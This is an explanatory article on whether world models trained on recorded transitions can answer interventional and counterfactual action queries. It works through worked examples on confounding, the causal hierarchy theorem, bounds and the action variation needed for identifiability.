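# Can a world model trained only on observed transitions answer counterfactual action queries?

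## What is a world model being asked when it is asked "what if I had acted differently?"

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes. From what has happened so far, and usually an action, it predicts the environment's next state or the next observation of it, such as a camera image. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018, Schmidhuber and David Ha showed that an agent could learn to act entirely inside simulations generated by such a model. The term now covers systems as different as Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates interactive environments, and Meta's V-JEPA 2, which supports robot planning. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical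 Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), researchers still disagree on what a world model is and what it should predict.

These systems all learn from transitions. A transition is one recorded step, made up of what came before, the action if anyone logged it, and what came after. Transitions are factual data because each one shows the outcome of the one action the agent took. Nearly every difficulty with "what if" arises because the outcomes of the other actions are missing.

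### Three questions about one boat

*Counterfactual World Models*, a 2026 paper on this problem, uses a boat as its example. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) has the boat pick a heading while a current that no instrument records pushes it off course. Write s for where the boat is, a for the action, s' for where it ends up, and ε for the hidden disturbance, meaning any unrecorded influence on the outcome. Here ε is the current. Elsewhere it might be wind, friction or motor wear. The physics of the river is then a function F:

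s' = F(s, a, ε)

Suppose the boat starts at position 0 on a line across the river. The rudder moves it 2 metres in the direction chosen, right or left. The current also moves it 3 metres, to the right or left with equal probability. The effects of rudder and current don't add so neatly for a real boat, but this simplified example is enough to distinguish three questions.

Prediction means estimating where the boat will probably be next if its usual skipper keeps steering as usual. This is P(s' | s), the probability of the next state given the present one. It depends on the behaviour policy, which is whatever chose the actions in the recorded data. If a skipper picks right rudder nine times in ten, whatever the current is doing, the boat ends up on average 1.6 metres to the right. A skipper who picked right rudder more or less often would change that average, even if the river stayed the same.

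An interventional query asks what would happen if somebody imposed a particular action a' now. It is written P(s' | s, do(a')), where "do" means that the action is set from outside and does not depend on the skipper's habits. If somebody imposes left rudder, the boat ends up either 1 metre to the right or 5 metres to the left, with equal odds, so the average is 2 metres to the left. The answer averages over all the currents that might occur, and no model can do better before the boat has moved.

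A counterfactual query starts from an event that has already happened. Suppose the skipper chose right rudder and the boat ended up 5 metres to the right. The query is where it would have ended up with left rudder in the same current. Only a current pushing to the right could have carried the boat that far, so with left rudder it would have ended up 1 metre to the right. In symbols, the answer is F(s, a', ε), with ε held at the value it had in the real event. The interventional average of 2 metres to the left is a bad answer, and the boat cannot even land there.

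The answers to the last two queries can differ completely. *Sufficient Causes* (Judea Pearl, 2019) describes a player who wins a dollar for guessing a fair coin toss correctly and loses one for guessing wrong. The choice of guess doesn't affect the expected winnings, yet a player who has just won can safely say, "Had I acted differently I would have lost."

The answers to the three kinds of question can differ widely even when all three are about the same thing. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) works them out for an imaginary drug. In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. But if everybody took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug looks helpful in the records because doctors mostly prescribed it for a symptom that only people with natural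 resistance to the disease develop. Of the patients who did not take the drug and died, about 2% would have survived if they had taken it.

### How to rerun an event

The boat equation is a small structural causal model, which is a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and a hidden disturbance. We can rerun these equations with one variable set by hand. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) describes the standard three-step method for computing counterfactuals with such a model. In the river example, the steps are as follows.

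1. Abduction: infer the hidden disturbance from what happened. The boat moved 5 metres to the right and the rudder accounts for 2 of them, so the current must have supplied the other 3.
2. Action: remove whatever rule chose the rudder setting and put left rudder in its place. Leave everything else alone, including the current just inferred.
3. Prediction: run the equation again. Left rudder takes the boat to −2, the current adds 3, and the boat arrives at 1 metre to the right.

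An interventional query skips the abduction, applies the altered action directly, and averages over every current that might occur. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, uses a dice game to explain the extra requirement of a counterfactual query. To say what would have happened, one has to know whether the changed game would get "the same" roll or a new one.

On the toy river, the outcome reveals the current exactly. Often an outcome only narrows the possibilities, and abduction then yields a set of probabilities for ε instead of a single value. In another of Pearl's examples, one fair coin decides whether a room contains oxygen and another decides whether somebody strikes a match, and a fire needs both. Striking a match in such a room starts a fire half the time. Now suppose the only evidence is that there was no fire. That rules out one of the four combinations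 of coins. The other three are equally likely and only one includes oxygen, so the chance that a match would have started a fire drops to one third. The counterfactual answer is still an average, but only over the rooms that fit the evidence.

Everything above assumes that F is known. A learned world model has only recordings, which contain s, a and s' but never ε. What it can recover from them depends on a few standard conditions from causal inference.

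A query is identifiable if the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes its answer uniquely. If it is not identifiable, neither more of the same data nor a bigger network will help. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, argues that a causal analysis should then stop and report failure. A world model has no such stop built in, so it will produce a next state for any action it is given.

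A world model that takes actions as input learns what tended to follow each action in the recordings, P(s' | s, a'). This equals the interventional answer only if two conditions hold. First, there must be no hidden confounding, meaning that no unrecorded cause influences both the action chosen and the outcome. *Counterfactual World Models* gives the example of a skipper who feels the current and steers against it, while the log records the steering but not what the skipper felt. Second, the data must contain the queried action in the situation asked about, a condition called coverage, or positivity or overlap in statistics. For example, a model can't learn what a hard turn does from the logs of an autopilot that never turns hard.

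Counterfactual queries also need a coupling, a rule that pairs each result a could produce with the result a' would have produced in the same event. On the toy river, 5 metres to the right under right rudder is paired with 1 metre to the right under left rudder, because the same current produces both. The equation determines this pairing, but a log of single outcomes does not, and even perfect knowledge of each action's effects would not be enough to determine it.

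### What counts as an observed transition

"Trained only on observed transitions" sounds like one condition, but it describes at least four kinds of data.

Video without recorded actions is the most plentiful training data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes the open internet as the only source of physical data that currently scales to the diversity world models need, with robot recordings far behind. Waymo (2026), the self-driving car company, has already adapted its driving simulator from Genie 3, which learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. But a video of boats filmed from a riverbank, for example, shows how they move without recording how anyone used the rudder.

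Each logged transition includes the action, which a human driver, robot operator or automatic controller chose for some reason. Hidden confounding depends on whether the log also records that reason.

Randomising actions removes the reason behind each choice. The experimenter selects each action by a chance process unconnected to anything else in the system, as in a drug trial. If a random number generator sets a boat's rudder, the rudder setting cannot be a response to the current.

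Paired outcomes show the results of two different actions in the same event, with the same starting point and the same disturbance. They can't be observed on a real river, because the boat can make each trip only once, but a simulator can produce them. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used the driving simulator CARLA to rerun the same traffic with the car on a different path. This gave them both the original video and the one the camera would have recorded on the other path.

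The table shows roughly where each kind of data stands, supposing that there is an unlimited amount of it.

| Data | Prediction, P(s' \| s) | Interventional query, P(s' \| s, do(a')) | Counterfactual query, a' in the same event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video without actions | Yes | Not without further information about the actions | No |
| Logged actions chosen by someone | Yes | Yes, given coverage and no hidden confounding | Not without further assumptions |
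| Randomised actions | Yes, for the randomised policy | Yes, for the actions tried | Not without further assumptions |
| Paired outcomes | Yes, for the policy behind the recorded action | Yes, for the actions paired | Yes, for the actions paired |

### Who needs which answer

Planning needs only a good interventional model. A skipper deciding how to cross has not yet met the current and has no outcome to learn from, so it makes sense to compare rudder settings by what each would do across the possible currents.

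Someone investigating a collision has a complete log of the event and wants to know what a different action would have changed in that crash, not in crashes in general. Zhang and colleagues list incident analysis, safety auditing and liability among the uses of counterfactual prediction in driving. Courts have long asked the same kind of question. In civil cases, as Pearl describes the test, the defendant is responsible if, more likely than not, the injury would not have happened without the defendant's action.

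Credit assignment, the reinforcement learning problem of working out which of an agent's actions earned a reward, also concerns actions already taken. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example from football, in which Alice plays badly in a game with strangers but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. A learning rule that had put the chance of winning at 50% would treat a win as evidence that Alice's mistakes were good moves. Once the rule takes Megan's skill into account, the estimated chance of winning is already close to 100%, so Alice's play gets almost no credit for a win. Megan's skill affects the result independently of what Alice does, as the current does in the boat example.

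*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses a similar idea. Its method compares actions under the same noise, so the noise cancels out of the difference. In a test, an agent's early choice leads either to a branch where its last action decides the reward or to one where a coin flip does. When the rewards were very noisy, the method beat every other method in the comparison.

*Counterfactual World Models* says that the answer to a counterfactual query separates bad decisions from bad luck. The coin game suggests that this also requires the answer to an interventional query. A player who guesses heads and loses would have won with tails, but heads was not a bad decision, because no information available beforehand favoured tails. The counterfactual answer shows whether another action would have turned out better in this event. To judge whether the agent should have chosen that action,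 we need an interventional query that uses only the information the agent had at the time.

Predictions about the past can also be used to prepare for future decisions. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) trains policies on predictions of how past episodes would have gone under other actions. The aim is to base training on events that really occurred, whereas the usual method has the model make up episodes from scratch.

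### Two uses of the word "counterfactual"

Much of the literature on world models uses "counterfactual" for any rollout (a sequence of predicted steps) under an action other than the recorded one. Zidan and colleagues define a world model partly by its ability to produce "forward and counterfactual rollouts". Waymo says its simulator can produce "what if" counterfactual events, for example to check whether its car could safely have driven on instead of yielding. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Vista and Drive-WM papers make a similar claim for their driving models, based on videos generated under unusual manoeuvres.

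Zhang and colleagues object that such a model usually receives only the history up to the moment of choice and the new action, not the rest of the recording. In their example, a red car pulls out of a side street just after that moment. It would still have pulled out if the camera car had accelerated, but a model without the later footage has no basis for including it. The resulting video may show a plausible future, but it answers the interventional query at best.

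The looser usage has precedent in Pearl, who distinguishes "prospective" counterfactuals, which concern the average effect of an action not yet taken and which an experiment can in principle measure, from "retrospective" ones, which look back at what happened. More recent work, such as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), tends to reserve the word for the retrospective kind. This narrower sense is the useful one for world models, because under the looser one a model can be called counterfactual without ever using the outcome of the event in question. From here on, "counterfactual" refers to the same event with the same hidden disturbance.

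In computer vision, "counterfactual" also has an unrelated meaning. In *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023) train a network to fill in hidden parts of visual scenes, then extract various visual properties by comparing its predictions before and after a slight change to the input. The counterfactual here is the edited input, and the method does not involve an agent's alternative action or a shared disturbance.

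## Why can recorded behaviour give the wrong effect for an action?

Suppose a world model learns about driving from recordings of dashboard video and drivers' actions. The road is icy on half of the trips. The ice isn't visible in the video, but drivers can often feel it through the steering wheel, so they brake with probability 0.9 on ice and 0.1 on a dry road. Braking makes a crash less likely on both surfaces. It lowers the probability of a crash from 0.8 to 0.5 on ice and from 0.1 to 0.05 on a dry road.

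Braking lowers the crash rate from 0.8 to 0.5 on ice and from 0.1 to 0.05 elsewhere, but in the recordings, trips with braking have the higher crash rate overall. Nine in ten of the braking trips were on ice, so their crash rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.455. Only one in ten of the other trips were on ice, so their crash rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. A model fitted to these recordings will correctly predict that a car is more likely to crash when its driver brakes, but a planner that used the model to choose actions would avoid braking.

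If somebody imposed braking on every trip, only half of those trips would be icy, and the crash rate would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275. If nobody ever braked, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

More recordings wouldn't correct the error, because a different world would produce the same ones. In that world there is no ice or other hidden cause. Drivers brake at random, half the time, and the brakes are so badly made that braking raises the probability of a crash from 0.17 to 0.455.

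| Crash rate | Braking | Not braking |
|---|---|---|
| In the recordings, in both worlds | 0.455 | 0.17 |
| If imposed, in the world with hidden ice | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| If imposed, in the world with bad brakes | 0.455 | 0.17 |

Braking prevents crashes in one world and causes them in the other, but no statistical test on the recordings could distinguish the two. We reject the second world because of knowledge about brakes that didn't come from the recordings.

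The same thing happens when actions and outcomes are continuous. *Causal Generative Modeling for Confounding Robust Treatment Evaluation* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a system with a hidden variable U, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The action is X = −U/2 and the reward is Y = −X² + U². In the recordings U always equals −2X, so every data point lies on the curve Y = 3X², and rewards seem to grow as the action moves away from zero. But the average reward from imposing an action x is 1 − x², which falls as x moves away from zero. A regression fitted the recorded rewards perfectly, but at x = 1 the fitted curve gives 3, while the true average is 0. The paper also gives a second system with the same recordings, in which Y = ¾U² and the action has no effect on the reward.

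### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is normal. They sort the facts about a system into three layers (associational, interventional and counterfactual), which match the three questions about the boat. A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one for a structural causal model M if every structural causal model of the same observed variables that agrees with M on all the lower-layer facts also agrees with it on all the higher-layer facts. If the interventional layer collapsed to the associational one, recordings alone would determine the effect of every action. The causal hierarchy theorem is that, for almost every structural causal model, no layer collapses to a lower one.

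The theorem covers models with no causal loops and finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values. If we count models that give the same answer to every counterfactual query as one model, each distinct model is a point in a region of a finite-dimensional space, and its coordinates are probabilities. "Almost every" means that the points where any collapse occurs have zero volume (Lebesgue measure zero). The probability of drawing one of them at random from any smooth distribution over the region is therefore zero.

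Interventional facts sometimes settle every counterfactual. For example, if X is a coin toss and Y always copies X, then Y's response to each value of X is certain. But recordings alone never settle the effects of every intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every structural causal model, there is another with the same recorded distribution but different effects. If the observed variables depend on each other, they construct a model in which one hidden variable sets all of them, so that none affects any other. If the observed variables are all independent, they add a dependence that doesn't change the recorded distribution. In one of their examples, treatment and recovery look like two independent fair coins. This is consistent with a useless treatment, but also with one that would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters if doctors gave it to everybody.

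The theorem leaves open the possibility of learning effects from recordings. Collapse involves a comparison with every conceivable structural causal model. An assumption such as "drivers can't detect ice" rules out many of these models, and those that remain may all give the same answer for the effect in question. The theorem also concerns whole layers. Without a collapse, at least one higher-layer query has no settled answer, but others may have one. The theorem also doesn't indicate how large the error will be in a particular case.

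Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat the need for extra assumptions as part of what separates causal inference from the study of associations. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version of the theorem that allows infinitely many variables. They conclude that any assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactuals from experiments is impossible to verify statistically, even if we know the order in which the variables occur. The two braking worlds show a similar problem with inferring the effects of interventions from recordings. The assumption that there is no hidden cause is true in one world and false in the other, but the recordings are the same, so they cannot verify it.

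Describing the world in better variables doesn't help either. Many world models predict learned summaries of images rather than pixels. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a form of the theorem for coarse variables computed from finer ones, and the cases of collapse again have measure zero.

### What the recordings still rule out

Recordings do narrow the possible effects of an action. In the icy world, half of the drivers braked, and 0.455 of them crashed. The other half didn't brake, and if somebody had made them, anywhere between none and all of them might have crashed. The crash rate under imposed braking is at least 0.5 × 0.455 = 0.2275 and at most 0.2275 + 0.5 = 0.7275. Likewise, the rate under imposed non-braking is between 0.085 and 0.585. Both worlds fit within these bounds, and nobody can tighten them without further assumptions.

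Subtracting one range from the other puts the effect of braking on the crash rate between −0.3575 and +0.6425. With two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, this interval always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so assumption-free bounds can never establish whether an action helps or harms.

The bounds for a single action are as wide as the share of recordings in which somebody took a different action. This is a problem for world models, which usually deal with many possible actions over many steps. If each step of a planned ten-step sequence matches what drivers did half the time, independently of the other steps, the whole sequence matches about one recording in a thousand. The bounds on the outcome of imposing the sequence then cover more than 99.9% of the possible range.

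A mild assumption can narrow the bounds considerably. Suppose braking doesn't raise the crash rate, either among the drivers who braked or among those who didn't. The overall crash rate in the recordings is 0.3125, so making everyone brake could not raise it, and making everyone stop braking could not lower it. The bounds shrink to 0.2275–0.3125 for braking and 0.3125–0.585 for not braking. The recordings now limit the size of the effect, though its direction comes from the assumption.

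Zhang and Bareinboim take a different approach for continuous actions and outcomes. They prove that models with a finite number of hidden states can approximate both the recordings and the average effects of any system with one continuous action and one continuous outcome, assuming only that the action comes first and that the average effect is a reasonably well-behaved function. They then fit a flexible model of this kind, which yields a probability distribution over possible effects. This makes the uncertainty visible, but where the recordings don't determine the effect, the shape of the distribution depends partly on the prior, however much data there is.

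### When the recorded effect is the right one

There is no hidden confounding if whatever chose the actions used only information the model also receives, plus randomness unrelated to the hidden disturbance. A model trained on the recordings can then answer interventional queries correctly.

To see why, let h stand for everything the model receives before the action, such as earlier images and actions. The next state s' depends on h, the action a and the hidden disturbance ε. If somebody imposes the action, we average over the disturbances that might be present given h:

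P(s' | h, do(a)) = Σ P(s' | h, a, ε) P(ε | h), summing over ε

In the recordings, the behaviour policy chose the action, and its choice may be a clue to the disturbance:

P(s' | h, a) = Σ P(s' | h, a, ε) P(ε | h, a), summing over ε

The two right-hand sides differ only in their last factor, so they are equal if P(ε | h, a) = P(ε | h). This holds if the policy computed its action from h and a random number η that is independent of ε given h. Once h is known, the action depends only on η, so it gives no information about ε. Therefore P(s' | h, a) = P(s' | h, do(a)).

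The proof makes two other assumptions. The first is that imposing an action replaces only the rule that chose it and leaves the rest of the world unchanged. The second is coverage, which means that the policy sometimes took action a when the history was h. Otherwise P(s' | h, a) is undefined. How much the actions have to vary in practice is a separate question.

Many world models predict an average outcome rather than a full distribution. *Counterfactual World Models* notes that the same conditions are enough for these models. If the conditions hold, the difference between a model's predictions for two actions is the average effect of switching from one to the other in that situation.

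Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, prove the result for robots that handle objects whose mass and friction the robot can't observe. They stress that hidden variables alone don't cause confounding. The bias arises when the driver acts on information that the model lacks. Suppose the drivers can't detect the ice either, and brake half the time on any surface. The recorded crash rates would then be 0.275 with braking and 0.45 without, which are the correct effects. The model's predictions would still be uncertain, because its inputs don't indicate whether a particular road is icy, but they wouldn't be biased.

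This makes some logs much safer than others. If an automatic controller chose its actions from a camera image, and the model receives the same image, the condition holds even if the image shows very little. A human driver also hears the tyres, feels the wheel and remembers that the last bend was slippery, and the log may contain none of this. Some unlogged influences are harmless, though. If a driver brakes to the beat of a song on the radio, leaving the song out of the log causes no error as long as it has no other connection to crashes.

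### Confounding by leaving things out of the model

A model can fail the condition even when the log is complete. Some world models save computation by predicting the distant result of a series of actions without predicting or receiving the observations in between. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) calls these partial models. It includes MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play board games and Atari video games, as an example. If the agent used the intermediate observations to choose its actions, they become hidden causes for a model that leaves them out.

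In their example, an agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear earns 1 point, hugging the grizzly loses half a point, and running away earns nothing. The plan "enter the forest, then hug" is worth 0.25 points on average. But if the agent hugged 95% of the teddy bears and 5% of the grizzlies in its past experience, then 95% of the recorded hugs went to teddy bears, and a model trained only on actions and rewards will value the plan at 0.925. If the agent could instead stay at home for 0.6 points, an agent relying on this model would still enter the forest, where even hugging every teddy bear and running from every grizzly earns only 0.5 on average.

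The error grows as the behaviour policy improves, because when the agent is better at telling the bears apart, its hugs are stronger evidence of which bear it met. Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for the forest and worked out what each kind of model would learn from unlimited data. The ordinary partial model's value for its best plan was more unrealistic when the behaviour policy was better.

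One correction is to log an extra variable that lies between what the agent knows and what it does. This can be the action the agent intended before random exploration changed it. The model learns to predict the intention and learns the outcome for each combination of intention and action. In the icy road example, the car could occasionally override its driver at random and log both what the driver wanted and what the car did. When the driver wants to brake and the car brakes, the crash rate is 0.455. When the car brakes against the driver's wishes, the road is icy only one time in ten, so the crash rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095. Half the drivers want to brake, so the two rates have equal weight, and their average is 0.275. This is the correct effect of braking, even though nobody recorded the ice.

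Without the overrides, the log would contain no cases of drivers braking when they didn't want to. Logging the agent's entire internal state instead of its intended action would preserve more information, but the model would then have to predict that state, which is often large and full of irrelevant detail. An intended action has only a few possible values.

In tests, an agent that planned with the corrected model stayed at home when it should, while one that planned with the uncorrected model kept going into the forest. Agents using the uncorrected model also earned visibly less reward in a simplified Pac-Man game. In a 3D maze where food appeared at random on the left or right, the corrected model's simulated runs ended at food about half the time, as they should, while the uncorrected model's runs did so too often. The correction covers changes in how the agent chooses its actions, but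 not other changes to the environment.

### A model that treats its own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a related failure in sequence models, which predict the next item in a stream of actions and observations. In its example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's record correctly learns that a prize follows whichever box the expert opens.

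When the model chooses instead, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. That choice enters its history just as an expert's would. The model then assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. In their analysis, an expert's action is evidence about the hidden state of the world, but the model's own action isn't. The model should update the probabilities of the hidden states using what it observes after its action, but not the fact that it chose that action.

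They tried both kinds of update on a gambling game with five slot machines. The best machine paid out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. In the model, an expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three twenty-round runs it settled on a wrong machine. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more machines early on and favoured the best one by the end of all three runs. Six short runs illustrate the problem more than they test it, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them.

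Ortega and colleagues regard self-delusion as distinct from the usual confounding problem, presumably because the model represents the expert accurately and the error only arises when the model acts. But the arithmetic is the same, and a world model can make this error when a planner feeds it imagined actions. On the icy road, imagined braking would raise the model's implied probability of ice from 0.5 to 0.9. The error would persist over several steps, because the model would simulate the rest of the trip on a road that was probably icy.

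The problem disappears if the observations reveal the hidden state, and shrinks as they come closer to revealing it. Otherwise, training can remove it if an expert is available to show what they would have done in the situations the model's own actions lead to. Recordings of experts can't replace this live help, because once the model picks an action the recorded expert didn't, the recording no longer shows what happens next. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a different hidden state, such as one with the prize in the other box. Ortega and colleagues point out that this would be true even if the dataset contained every possible sequence, and in 2021 they considered the problem open.

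### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to log what the policy used. If z is the missing information, the correct effect is

P(s' | h, do(a)) = Σ P(s' | h, a, z) P(z | h), summing over z

With a sensor that detects ice, this gives 0.275 and 0.45 for the two actions. However, somebody has to know what the policy used and be able to measure it, which is realistic for a robot controller but much less so for a human driver. There must also be recordings of each action for every value of z. If drivers always braked on ice, an ice sensor would show why they braked but not what would have happened if they hadn't. Bareinboim and colleagues' rule for choosing z excludes anything that the action itself affects, such as whether the car skidded after braking, so adding more logged variables to z isn't always better.

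Often only a proxy for the missing cause is available. Suppose a thermometer reads "cold" on 80% of icy roads and 20% of dry ones. Using it in place of z changes the estimated crash rates to about 0.42 for braking and 0.22 for not braking. Braking still looks harmful because, among roads with the same reading, drivers know more than the thermometer shows. If we know the thermometer's error rates, and its errors are unrelated to braking or crashing, we can calculate the exact answer. Without known error rates, two separate proxies are sometimes enough, but then we need assumptions about how each relates to the hidden cause, the action and the outcome.

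An instrument is something that changes the action but has no other connection to the outcome. One example is a dashboard light that comes on at random and prompts some drivers to brake. It raises the braking rate from 0.9 to 1 on ice and from 0.1 to 0.5 on dry roads. The share of all drivers who brake rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the crash rate falls by 0.025. Among the drivers who brake only because of the light, braking therefore lowers the crash rate by 0.025/0.25 = 0.1. This estimate now has the right sign, but it is smaller than the 0.175 reduction for the whole population because the light mostly affected drivers on dry roads, where braking prevents fewer crashes. An instrument measures the effect on those whose behaviour it changes, assuming it never changes anyone's behaviour in the opposite direction. Extending the result to everybody else requires another assumption.

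Randomising the action itself avoids all these complications, but it is expensive and can be dangerous, for example when the action is braking a car in traffic. It therefore makes sense to combine a few experiments with a large confounded log. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2020) proposes a formal setting for this in reinforcement learning, where an agent makes a series of decisions. The setting extends the Markov decision process, a step-by-step model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The extended version, called a confounded Markov decision process, also allows for hidden causes in the recorded data and describes how that data differs from what the agent collects when it acts for itself. The method uses both sources to estimate the agent's remaining uncertainty, and gives the agent a bonus for exploring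 where that uncertainty is large.

*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) applies the same idea to world models when the agent sees only part of the state. It fits a single transition model with hidden variables to both the log and the experiments, so the log limits the possible explanations of the experiments. The method gives correct answers when the log is infinitely large, and it worked on two small artificial problems. However, the model has to learn the hidden variables as well as the dynamics, which is harder than ordinary world modelling.

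## How much must the recorded actions vary?

Even when a log includes every action and there is no hidden confounding, it may leave the effects of the actions open. The simplest example has one number z for the state and one number a for the action, and the next state is

z' = Az + Ba

Suppose the state follows z' = Az + Ba, where A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next and B is the effect of the action. If the behaviour policy always sets a = z, every recorded transition satisfies z' = (A + B)z, so the data determine the sum of A and B but neither value separately. If the sum is 0.8, then A = 0.5, B = 0.3 and A = 0.2, B = 0.6 both fit every transition. At z = 1, both pairs predict 0.8 for the recorded action, a = 1, but for a = −1 the first predicts 0.2 and the second predicts −0.4. The pair A = 1, B = −0.2 also fits, although its negative B means that the action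 pushes the state in the opposite direction from the other two pairs.

The actions in this log vary as much as the states do, but the state explains all of that variation. The excitation margin, m, measures how much of the variation in actions the state leaves unexplained. It is the variance of the unexplained part in the direction of action space where that part varies least. In this log, m = 0. It would also be zero for a driver who varies steering and braking but always brakes in proportion to the steering, because the log couldn't be used to separate the effect of steering from the effect of braking.

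### What enough variation can recover

A world model usually receives images, so it must infer both the state and the effects of actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which it can do both. The paper studies a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that predicts learned features of the next observation rather than its pixels.

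In their setting, the state z is a list of numbers and the model receives x = g(z). The function g is unknown but invertible, so an observation may represent the state differently but keeps all of its information. The next state is Az + Ba plus noise, where A and B are now matrices and the noise is independent of the state and the action. States, actions and noise follow normal distributions, and the distribution of states stays the same over time.

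The model consists of an encoder h, which turns observations into features, and a predictor F. Training minimises the average squared distance between the prediction F(h(x), a) and h(x'), the features of the next observation. The features must follow a standard normal distribution. Without this constraint, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every observation the same features.

One danger is that the encoder learns a distorted version of the state because the distortion is easier to predict. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues define a representation margin. Let R be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state. Each eigenvalue of R is the share of the variance in one direction of the state that the model can predict. For a purely nonlinear feature, such as the square of a coordinate with its average subtracted, that share is at most the square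 of the largest eigenvalue. The representation margin is therefore

(smallest eigenvalue of R) − (largest eigenvalue of R)²

With eigenvalues of 0.6 and 0.5, the margin is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, so every true direction is more predictable than any nonlinear feature. With eigenvalues of 0.6 and 0.2, the margin is 0.2 − 0.36 = −0.16, and the encoder might do better by replacing the less predictable direction with a nonlinear function of the other.

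Their Theorem 1 states that if the representation margin and m are both positive, every model that reaches the lowest possible training loss recovers the state and the average effects of actions, up to a rotation or reflection Q. That is, h(x) = Qz, and the predictor gives Q(Az + Ba) for every state and action. Q leaves all distances unchanged, so it does not harm a planner that looks for a predicted state close to its goal. The result covers even actions that the policy rarely takes, because normally distributed variation occasionally produces actions of any size.

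The theorem assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and, at least as importantly, linear dynamics. Linear dynamics make B the same in every state, so if the recorded actions vary in one situation, a model can learn their effects in all of them. This doesn't hold for a robot arm, because the same movement has one effect when the arm is touching a block and another when it isn't.

Zhang and colleagues kept m at 1 and varied the representation margin from −0.26 to 0.24. The errors fell smoothly as the margin rose, with no jump at zero. A positive margin is therefore sufficient for recovery, but models can nearly achieve it without one.

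### Small variation, large errors

Theorem 1 requires only that m is above zero, so in principle even very slight exploration noise is enough. But real training never reaches the exact minimum of the loss, and when m is small, a model can predict the effects of actions very badly while its training loss is close to that minimum.

In the scalar example, suppose the true values are A = 0.5 and B = 0.3, and the policy's action a is now z plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that has learned A = 0.2 and B = 0.6 makes an error of 0.3 × (a − z). On the recorded data, this adds 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009 to the mean squared error. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, it would add 0.09, 100 times as much.

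Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any δ > 0, some predictor has an excess error of δ on the recorded policy and δ/m on a broader set of actions, where m is the variance of the recorded actions in the direction where they vary least. They construct the predictor by giving it the wrong response in that direction. The broader set has the same average action in each state, but a variance of 1 in every direction. If a policy adds exploration noise with standard deviation σ, then m = σ², so σ = 0.1 makes the error 100 times larger on the broader set. Zhang and colleagues call this larger error counterfactual, but it is an error about interventional queries because it concerns the average effects of actions.

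The factor 1/m is attainable, but it is not an upper bound. A trained model may do much better if its errors don't lie in the weakest direction. It may also do worse, because a flexible network can be accurate on the transitions the policy usually produces and badly wrong about actions too rare to affect the loss.

More data helps here, unlike with hidden confounding. In the scalar example, the variance of the estimate of B is proportional to 1/(nm), where n is the number of transitions. A policy with σ = 0.1 therefore needs 100 times as many transitions as one with σ = 1 to give an equally precise estimate, and no number of transitions is enough if σ = 0.

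Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of σ in simulated systems with two-dimensional states and actions, using 100,000 transitions for each model. They raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, kept the overall spread of the actions constant, and tested every model on the same wider set of actions. At σ = 0, the models made accurate predictions for the policy's own actions, but they made large errors on the wider set and had not separated A from B. Both problems shrank as σ rose. The encoder was accurate throughout, so the errors came from the lack of variation in the actions.

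The errors also affected planning. From 210 six-step action sequences, a planner picked the one whose predicted endpoint was closest to a goal. For each goal, one of the sequences reached it exactly, so a planner with a perfect model would always have succeeded. When the training actions varied little, the chosen sequence often ended far from where the model had predicted. The average distance from the goal fell sharply as σ rose, and was almost zero when the actions were well varied.

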